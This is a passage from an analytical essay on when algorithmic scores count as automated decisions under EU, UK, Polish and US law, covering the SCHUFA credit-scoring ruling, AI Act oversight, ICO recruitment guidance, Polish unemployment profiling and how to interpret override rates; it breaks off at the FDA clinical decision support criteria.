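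The case was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions. Lending was an obvious candidate for such a rule because large companies were already letting programs decide on customers' credit in 1977.

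### The refused loan

SCHUFA tells its clients how likely a consumer is to meet payment commitments. It groups the consumer with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that the consumer will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

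SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question of Article 22 to the CJEU. SCHUFA argued that the reference was inadmissible, partly because it had already erased the disputed score, but the CJEU accepted the reference.

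OQ's score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's commentary on the case, Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). That may sound high for someone who cannot get a loan. Suppose the figure is the probability that she will repay, and a bank lends 1,000 euros to each of 100 people like her. It earns 50 euros on every loan that a customer repays and loses 500 on every loan that a customer does not. About 86 people repay, which brings in 4,300 euros, but the other 14 cost the bank 7,000. The bank breaks even at the probability *p* where expected gains equal expected losses:

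50*p* = 500(1 − *p*), so *p* = 500/550, or about 91 per cent

A bank with these costs would refuse everyone who scores below 91. Another bank that charged more interest and earned 100 euros on each repaid loan would break even at about 83 per cent, so it could lend to OQ.

SCHUFA has a good argument that the bank makes the decision, because the agency produces the score but each bank chooses the cut-off for refusal. But the bank chooses its cut-off once, for everybody, and after that only the score determines which side of it a particular applicant falls on. If no one at the bank looks any further, the agency's calculation is the last step at which anything about OQ herself affects the outcome.

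### How the Court applied Article 22

The CJEU identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU interpreted the word broadly, relying partly on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. The recital mentions a "measure" that significantly affects someone and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded that a "decision" could include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

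The second condition was largely undisputed. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which in the GDPR means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability. The CJEU applied this condition to the agency's calculation, not to what happened at the bank, so it did not need to know whether a bank employee had opened OQ's file.

The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that the score therefore affects the applicant significantly, which met the third condition. It held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

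Genicot thinks the judges curiously swapped two of the conditions. They considered whether credit is the kind of matter Article 22 covers when they asked if there was a decision, and whether the score determined the outcome of the application when they asked about its effects. The swap doesn't change the result, but it shows that the result depends on how the banks use the score. SCHUFA's calculation would have been the same if every bank had given the score little weight.

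This reasoning also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person rubber-stamp the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that a token human review does not exempt a decision from the article, but applying that advice requires finding out what the reviewer actually did. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant can instead point to the agency's score, which no person reviews individually, and show that banks nearly always refuse a loan when it is low.

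### The gap the Court wanted to close

The second part of the reasoning is that if only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the score to OQ. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ could not have demanded this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score, so each company could have sent her to the other.

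The agency would also have avoided the other requirements of Article 22. The CJEU said that, because three parties are involved, this created a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. It also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected objects. An organisation may make a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the outcome. The court said that a national law authorising such decisions must provide the same rights.

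OQ's case shows that the gap is real, but it is a better argument for a right to an explanation than for calling the score a decision. A legislature could require agencies to explain every score without prohibiting any. Genicot points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee and to name the main factors that lowered it, whatever the score is used for. The CJEU could not enact a rule like that. The GDPR ties the stronger right to information to automated decisions, so the court could give OQ the information only by bringing SCHUFA under the whole of Article 22.

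The argument is also weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank then has both the score and the method, and an applicant who receives a fully automated refusal can ask the bank to explain them. If an employee signs the refusals, it again matters whether that employee had any real influence. Two applicants refused loans by officers who follow a score could therefore have to prove different things, depending on who calculated the score.

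### A score that changes half the outcomes

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases, and did not itself examine any bank's lending. A high refusal rate among people with low scores doesn't show how much the score contributed, because the bank might have refused many of them anyway. Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications from people with low scores, and that we could learn what the loan officers would have done without seeing the scores.

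| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 200 | 200 |
| Refused by officers who saw the score | 190 | 120 |
| Refused by the same officers without the score | 180 | 20 |
| Extra refusals because of the score | 10 | 100 |

Bank A refuses 95 per cent of these applicants, which fits the phrase "almost all cases". Yet the score changed only ten outcomes, perhaps because most of the applicants also had low incomes or large debts that the officers could see. Bank B refuses 60 per cent, but the score changed the result for half of the applicants. An applicant with a low score therefore has much more reason to want an explanation of the score at bank B.

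The judgment does not settle whether the score counts as a decision at bank B. The bank's officers arguably draw strongly on the score, since seeing it leads them to refuse six times as many people. But 80 low scorers still get their loans, which makes it harder to say that the score plays a determining role. The test could be applied to each applicant separately, so that the score was a decision only for the 100 people whose result it changed. But no one could identify those people, because an officer who has seen a score cannot reliably say what she would have done without it.

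A workable test would have to measure how many outcomes the score changes across all of a bank's decisions. The bank could do this by hiding the score from its officers for a random sample of applications and comparing the refusals with those in the rest. This would be better evidence than the refusal rate alone, and fairer to careful officers who happen to agree with nearly every low score.

Genicot's main criticism of the ruling is that, even with a good measure, the agency may not know in time whether its score counts as a decision. The same score may be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion but not when another weighs it with other information. The GDPR requires an agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, a point Genicot takes from the scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. At that stage, the agency may not know who will use the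 score or how, since landlords, employers and insurers may use it as well as banks.

Credit agencies could object that their legal duties now depend on the behaviour of clients they do not control. A lender that rarely departs from accurate scores may bring its supplier under the stricter rules, even when departing more often would mean making more bad loans or refusing more people who would have repaid. Agencies might respond by making clients promise not to rely too heavily on a score. Such a promise could lead to real reviews, or loan officers might only write down a second reason for decisions still based on the score.

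Genicot nevertheless welcomes the ruling and suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. Agencies would then know in advance what the law requires of them. But unless one of the exceptions applied, this would also prohibit scores that a loan officer uses as one piece of evidence among several, which is ordinary decision support. The American approach seems better suited to the problem, because the duty to explain comes with the score and lenders remain free to use it as support.

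### What an agency has to explain

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only provision that might have done so was Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could, because the section regulated how people use scores and not how agencies create them. If the section turned out to be incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

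In February 2024 the German government approved a draft section 37a to replace it. The draft covered both the creation and the use of scores, and would have banned the use of certain data in them, including addresses and information from social networks. Parliament did not pass the draft before the early election of February 2025, so it lapsed.

The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. Rijo reports that the judges held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the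 competent authority or court instead of refusing. An Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The judgment adds that giving someone a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell them how much different data would have changed the result. For example, SCHUFA might tell OQ that her score would have been 93 instead of 86 without one unpaid bill. If she thinks the bill is wrong, she then knows that contesting it could raise her score.

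She still might not know whether a score of 93 would have got her the loan. It would have at a bank that requires 91, as in the earlier example, but the agency may not know the bank's cut-off. The SCHUFA ruling obliges the company that has the scoring method to explain it. The bank sets the cut-off, so a full explanation of the refusal may need information from both companies.

### The AI Act's test of influence

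How much a system influences a decision also matters under the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. The Act requires measures such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it does not prohibit automated decisions in general. High-risk uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

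- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that sorts loan documents by type would probably qualify. A program might also qualify if it compares an officer's past refusals with her usual pattern and flags the unusual ones for a colleague to review, provided that it does not profile anyone.

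Under the AI Act, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, so credit scores do not qualify for the exemption. An AI system intended for credit scoring is high-risk whichever bank uses it. The developer can know this before anybody uses the system, which spares agencies the uncertainty that the SCHUFA ruling created. Some scores may still fall outside the Act, since it covers only AI systems and a simple formula that people wrote by hand may not be one.

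"Materially influencing" also seems to be a lower threshold than "draws strongly". A score that changes half the outcomes surely influences them materially, even if a court would hesitate to call it the decision. The lower threshold makes sense because the consequences are milder. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the AI Act allows high-risk systems if the companies involved meet its requirements.

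Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for decisions people will make, as decision support systems do.

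Article 14 is about what officers are able to do, so a bank could satisfy much of it even if its officers accepted every score. They might know about automation bias and be able to overrule the system but never do so. The article sets no minimum override rate, which is sensible because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong and how often its users can tell. A regulator who wants to know whether oversight is working therefore has to look at what officers do when a score is wrong.

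Better oversight under the AI Act may also weaken an applicant's rights under the GDPR. If a bank's officers begin to weigh the scores properly, the bank no longer draws strongly on them. The agency's score may then stop being a decision under the GDPR, and the applicant may lose the right to have the agency explain its logic. Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for this by letting a person affected by certain decisions ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a loan, that organisation is the bank, which usually cannot say how the agency calculated the score.

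The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The new dates apply to both Article 6(3) and Article 14. The Council of the EU gave the amendments its final approval in late June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

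### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of situations in which an organisation may make one. The list contains the three existing exceptions: contract, law and consent.

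AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the Commission for moving away from a general ban. "Prohibited unless" and "allowed only if" logically permit the same decisions, but the wording could still matter in court. The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning partly because it read Article 22 as a prohibition that protects people, and judges might be less inclined to interpret the word broadly if the article began with what organisations may do.

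The proposal's other, more substantial change would have applied the contract exception even when a person could make the decision. At present, a bank that relies on the exception must show that the automated decision is *necessary* for the contract, and an applicant can reply that a loan officer could have decided instead, perhaps a day or two later. Under the Commission's version, that reply would fail. Since every loan requires some judgment about whether the borrower will repay, the exception could come to cover most online lending. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

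It is less clear whether this would help an agency like SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides how and why it uses personal data. An agency might argue that the borrower's contract with the bank is enough. If that argument failed, the agency would need consent or a law that authorises its scoring.

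The governments were cautious about the proposal. Their first compromise text accompanied the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February. It appears to have left out the redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the omission. The second text brought back an amendment in a milder form. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that several governments had asked to keep the prohibition with its limited exceptions, and that the text did so.

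According to the same note, part of the Commission's idea survived. The three exceptions kept their wording, but recital 38 of the amending law would explain that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if there are other ways to make it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override them, so judges would have more room to decide what "necessary" means than under the Commission's version.

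A leaked Council of the EU (2026) text from June includes the recital, and under its draft wording organisations would also have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. They would then be comparing automated methods only with each other. A bank that justifies automation as necessary for a contract would no longer have to consider whether a person ought to decide, which is the "not desirable" half of Ginzberg and Stohr's definition of decision support. That question would come up only if the applicant asked for human intervention after the refusal.

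The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, records that many governments were also uneasy about the lack of an impact assessment. Nobody had systematically set out what the changes to the GDPR would do, and this was a particular concern for the changes to its basic concepts. For Article 22, such an assessment might have estimated how many loan applications now reach a loan officer only because the law requires it, and how often the officer changes the result.

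The governments' ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the last changes strengthened the protection of trade secrets and asked the Commission to study whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. The agreed position is not law, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that talks can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position.

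Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft in June. It largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By late October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament had not adopted a position. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore has its original wording, and courts still interpret it under the SCHUFA ruling. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced its own version of the article.

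## Scores for job applicants in Britain and unemployed people in Poland

In Britain, a decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Employers who score job applicants often believe their decisions are not automated because a manager makes the final selection. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, looked at how such employers work, most thought they were using decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were making automated decisions.

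*Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, is based on the ICO's conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. The study is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. If the volunteers were more careful than other employers, the problem may be worse elsewhere.

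Many of the tools produced a "fit" score. A recruiter chose the qualities that suited the job, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and gave each a weight. An algorithm then calculated the score from a candidate's written application or skills test. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage themselves. They argued that this made the tools decision support.

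The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains why the ICO disagreed. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely.

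This casts doubt on official figures for automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of costs and benefits, cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of businesses reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because people are still involved. But its own recruitment study suggests that some of those organisations have mislabelled their systems. In another survey, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output, but that could include managers who only click through a list of low scorers.

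### Red, amber and green

The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the ratings and every candidate's answers, and she has been trained to review them all. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped those rejections, so they are automated decisions even though she clicked the button.

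Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool rates 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green application and on each of 150 amber ones. She rejects the other 150 amber applications unread and spends ten seconds on each red one. This takes her 22 and a half hours, including 100 minutes on the 600 red applications. The tool's ratings have in effect determined the outcome for 750 applicants, and she has made a real decision only about the remaining 250.

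She can also catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose that ten green candidates are unsuitable and 30 red ones are as good as the people she invites to interview. She can find the ten by reading their answers, but the 30 stay rejected. The employer never learns that they were good, because it never sees them do the job. The manager may therefore think that the tool's only fault is that it rates some candidates too highly.

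Some of the red ratings may be partly due to chance. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and reports in *Humanless Resources?* that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. With such a tool, a candidate near the boundary could be rated amber on one attempt and red on the next, and only the amber rating would give her a chance of having a person read her CV.

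The ICO contrasts this manager with a recruiter whose tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. The recruiter reviews each candidate's score, profile and answers, and weighs the tool's recommendation alongside other material such as CVs before deciding who should progress. The ICO regards this as meaningful human involvement.

An employer therefore cannot classify its whole hiring process as either human or automated. A successful candidate may have had a human decision while an unsuccessful one, in the same round and with the same manager, had an automated one. The ICO expects employers to treat everyone at a given stage consistently, so human involvement for only the high scorers is not enough.

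### The law since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation, with four articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22A defines an automated decision, Article 22B restricts some uses, and Article 22C lists the safeguards organisations must provide. Article 22D allows ministers to add to the safeguards by regulation.

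The old article was in effect a ban with exceptions, as the EU's still is. The new articles generally allow automated decisions if the safeguards are in place. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO finished gathering evidence from employers in January 2026, while the old article was still in force. An employer whose managers were rubber-stamping rejections at that time needed an exception, such as the candidate's explicit consent. It may now continue without one if it offers the safeguards and meets other data protection requirements.

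The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. Like the EU's Article 22, the rules cover only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application can be significant enough, but recommending a film usually is not.

In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. A shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself, and the till applies it. By the same reasoning, an employer that turns away applicants for a driving job because they have no licence is probably applying its own rule. A fit score is different because the system evaluates the applicant. This distinction makes sense, but it has the awkward result that an applicant rejected under a crude rule may have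 fewer rights to challenge the decision than one rejected because of a sophisticated score.

Two restrictions remain. If an automated decision relies even partly on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that justifies the decision. An organisation also cannot base an automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is a purpose, such as preventing crime, for which the law lets organisations use data without weighing the effect on the individual.

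For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says that a person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks; and
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

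The manager in the red, amber and green example can influence every outcome, has the authority to change it, and may be well trained. She fails the ICO's criteria because she does not review the red candidates' answers or take them into account. The British criteria are stricter on this point than the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which is mostly about what people are able to do. The ICO wants the person to meet the criteria each time they decide about someone.

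For this reason, the ICO does not accept occasional spot checks. If the manager reads 60 of the 600 red applications, the other 540 candidates still receive automated decisions. An employer also cannot rely on psychologists and managers having helped to design the score, because they did so before anybody applied and could not change the outcome for a particular candidate. It cannot rely on a person having typed in the data either, if the system then made the decision.

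The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. The ICO calls any later involvement human *intervention*, which is one of four safeguards for automated decisions. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must also give people information about the decision, let them put forward their point of view, and let them contest the result.

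Human involvement means that a person takes part in the decision without the candidate having to do anything, as when a recruiter reads her answers, disagrees with the tool's red rating and invites her to an interview. If the tool rejects her and a recruiter reads her answers only after she complains, that review is human intervention. It must be just as thorough, but the original decision was still automated. Spot checks do not satisfy the safeguard of human intervention, because the candidate has a right to ask for a review herself.

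For job applicants, a later review may be a poor substitute, because the organisation has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and may have filled the vacancy by then. An employer with only one post cannot easily offer it to a second person once it is filled, whereas a bank can still grant a loan three months late, though the customer may have gone elsewhere.

The ICO has apparently not finalised this guidance, so it is not yet clear what the consultation changed. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, but the schedule on the ICO's *Technology* page later gave "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still refers to "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions.

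The draft differs from the earlier guidance mainly because the law has changed. The ICO added material on which decisions the new articles cover, clarified the restrictions and wrote a new section on safeguards. Its view of rubber-stamping has not changed. In October 2026 it applied that view to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that organisations must consider the whole series, because human input at one step does not necessarily make the outcome a human decision. The guidance will also inform a formal code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. The code is expected to take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

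### The cost of reading every application

Employers buy these tools because they receive more applications than their staff can read. If a manager must weigh every candidate, the tools save much less work. The ICO acknowledges that such tools are explicitly designed to reduce human labour and so necessarily reduce human involvement. It still expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

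In the example with 1,000 applicants, the manager would have to read 750 more applications. At five minutes each, that would take 62.5 hours for one vacancy, or £1,250 if her time costs £20 an hour. She would also need to record how she reached each decision. Organisations and experts consulted by the ICO at a round table said a key challenge was how to ensure, and demonstrate, that human involvement was more than a token.

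The other option is to accept that the rejections are automated. If a full review takes half an hour, the employer could carry out 125 reviews in the time it would take to read those 750 applications. Automating openly would therefore save staff time unless more than one in six rejected candidates asked for a review. This leaves out the work of explaining the decisions, which could be substantial. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that people must receive information about their own decision, and that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough.

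The ICO estimates that reading its guidance will cost each organisation 111 pounds. It also estimates that about 44,000 businesses use automated decisions, so the total would be about 4.9 million pounds. The ICO expects further costs for changing procedures, testing for fairness and keeping records, but attributes most of these to the legislation. For an employer with many applicants, the guidance itself will cost little compared with either reading the applications or handling challenges.

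Another objection is that making a manager read every application could produce worse decisions at greater cost, because by her four-hundredth she may be less accurate and less consistent than the score. People in the ICO's research accepted that automation could make hiring fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with using it to filter CVs, though they also worried that it could introduce new biases.

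If the employer has evidence that the score works, this objection is a good reason to automate openly, with the safeguards, because candidates would know the decision was automated and could challenge it. It does not justify telling them that a person decided when the person only glanced at the rating. By the time the report came out, 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

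Suppose an employer instead requires its managers to open every application, and they do. They may still follow the score every time, either because they agree with it or because of automation bias. An obvious check is to count how often they depart from it. A system in Polish job centres shows the uses and limits of that count.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, according to a computer's estimate of their "employment potential". A clerk at the job centre interviewed each person and entered the answers into a program. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on human rights and the internet, the program scored each item from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a profile. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for.

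The interview added 15 pieces of information to what the office already held. An article published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes questions that sounded open but allowed only fixed answers. For example, clerks asked people about their main obstacle to returning to work, then had to choose one of 22 answers. If someone had both a sick child and no bus to the nearest town, the clerk could record only one of these as the main obstacle.

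About 2 per cent of people received the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third. In practice, the third profile was the worst for getting help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to receive it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, so the system reduced help for some of those who might need it most. An office with a limited budget may have reason to spend it where it is most likely to lead to a job, but doing so is a choice about who deserves public help, and here that choice was made through the scoring rules.

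Formally, the clerk made the final decision and could change the profile that the program selected, but the unemployed person had less power. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling blurred the criteria for receiving help, excluded large numbers of people from it and deprived them of a right of appeal. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, also called for a right to appeal against the profile.

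Clerks reportedly changed only about 0.58 per cent of profiles, or roughly six in every 1,000. If that is right, they can have done little for people with the third profile. About 330 of every 1,000 people would have received it, and about 324 would have remained in that group even if all six changes had moved someone out of it.

The low rate alone does not prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping, since they may have considered each case and agreed with the program. Official evaluation gives some reason to doubt that they trusted it that much. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44 per cent of local job centres found profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change. Still, a clerk can find a profile useless without thinking it wrong, for instance if she already knows what is in it.

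The figure could also miss some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who thought that a mother of three belonged in the second profile might have chosen the answers that would put her there, and the records would then contain no override. Such influence would have been hard to review and might have varied from one clerk to another.

Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that the 2014 law allowed the use of personal data without appropriate safeguards (*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*). According to AlgorithmWatch, the main argument was the rather formal one that parliament should have specified in the law which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government.

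The Constitutional Tribunal upheld the challenge on 6 June 2018 in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). The government then decided to scrap profiling, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. Because the case concerned who had the power to choose the data, it did not depend on how often the profiles were wrong or whether clerks had really considered them. A government could have met the main objection by passing a more detailed law while keeping the same scores and clerks.

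### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that its users change. To interpret it, one also needs to know how many of the outputs were wrong. If *W* outputs are wrong and users override *O* of them in total, the share of errors they correct is at most

*O*/*W*, or 100 per cent if *O* is larger than *W*

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and its users override six, which is close to the reported Polish rate.

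| Wrong outputs in 1,000 cases | Errors that six overrides could correct | Errors certain to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At most 6 (12 per cent) | 44 |
| 10 | At most 6 (60 per cent) | 4 |
| 5 | All 5 (100 per cent) | None |

The same override rate can reflect poor or excellent review, depending on how many outputs are wrong. If 50 are wrong, the users miss at least 88 per cent of the errors and their review offers little protection, but if five are wrong, they may have found every error and made one unnecessary change.

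These are also upper limits on how often users corrected errors, because all six overrides could have been changes to correct outputs. To rule this out, someone has to check whether each change was right, which is fairly easy with six cases. Finding errors among the 994 outputs that nobody changed is harder.

A high override rate does not prove careful review either. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a careless user reverses 100 outputs at random. On average, she will correct five errors and introduce 95 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 140. A regulator who required an override rate of at least 10 per cent could therefore increase human influence and make decisions much worse.

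The ICO suggests a more sensible use of the figure. If reviewers regularly change automated decisions after people challenge them, the system may have a fault that needs fixing. But people who think they have a good case are more likely to challenge a decision, so if reviewers change 40 per cent of challenged decisions, it does not follow that 40 per cent of all decisions were wrong.

An employer can estimate the error rate by having other people judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. In the recruitment example, two experienced recruiters might read 100 of the 600 red applications and agree that five of those candidates deserved an interview. The best estimate would then be that 5 per cent of the red ratings, or 30 in all, were wrong. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the employer would need a larger sample for a precise figure.

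Such a sample is a kind of spot check. Spot checks are a good way to find out whether the system works, although the ICO is right that they do not give the other candidates a human decision. An employer that stopped doing them because they do not count as human involvement would lose its best evidence about the people it rejects.

The sample measures the tool's errors. To test whether managers notice them, an employer can plant cases whose correct answer it already knows. It might write 20 strong applications, label them red and mix them in with the real ones without telling the manager. If she overrules the label on 12 of the 20, her detection rate is about 60 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If she overrules none, she is almost certainly not reading the red applications, because a manager who could spot half of such errors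 would miss all 20 only about once in a million tests.

The planted cases also help interpret the real overrides. Suppose this manager detects 60 per cent of planted errors and has correctly overridden six real ones. Then there were probably about ten real errors, since six is 60 per cent of ten, so about four good candidates are still among the rejected. If she had detected only 12 per cent of the planted errors, the same six overrides would suggest about 50 real errors, 44 of them uncorrected.

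This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A manager can easily notice a brilliant application labelled red, but may miss a real error involving a good candidate who writes badly. The employer should also plant some weak applications with correct red ratings, because otherwise a manager who promoted every red candidate would get a perfect result. The employer must remove the fictional candidates before they take interview places from real people.

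Such a test would have been harder to run in the Polish job centres, because often nobody can say for certain which help would get a particular person back to work. An office could have written 20 fictional life histories and asked several experienced advisers, working separately, to choose a profile for each. Where the advisers agreed, it could have shown clerks a different profile on the screen and counted how often they changed it. If the advisers disagreed about a history, the office would have learned that it had no agreed standard for judging the program or a clerk wrong in that case.

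## Clinical software in the United States and the doctor who reviews it

American law defines clinical decision support by whether the company that makes the software intends a doctor to be able to check its advice. This test applies when the company designs and labels the software, earlier than the test in Britain, where an employer has to show that somebody really reviewed a job application.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software as well as physical products such as pacemakers. A company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before it sells a device. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five categories of software, including clinical decision support, from the legal definition of a device.

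### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forms part of the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. A software function qualifies if its developer intends all of the following:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
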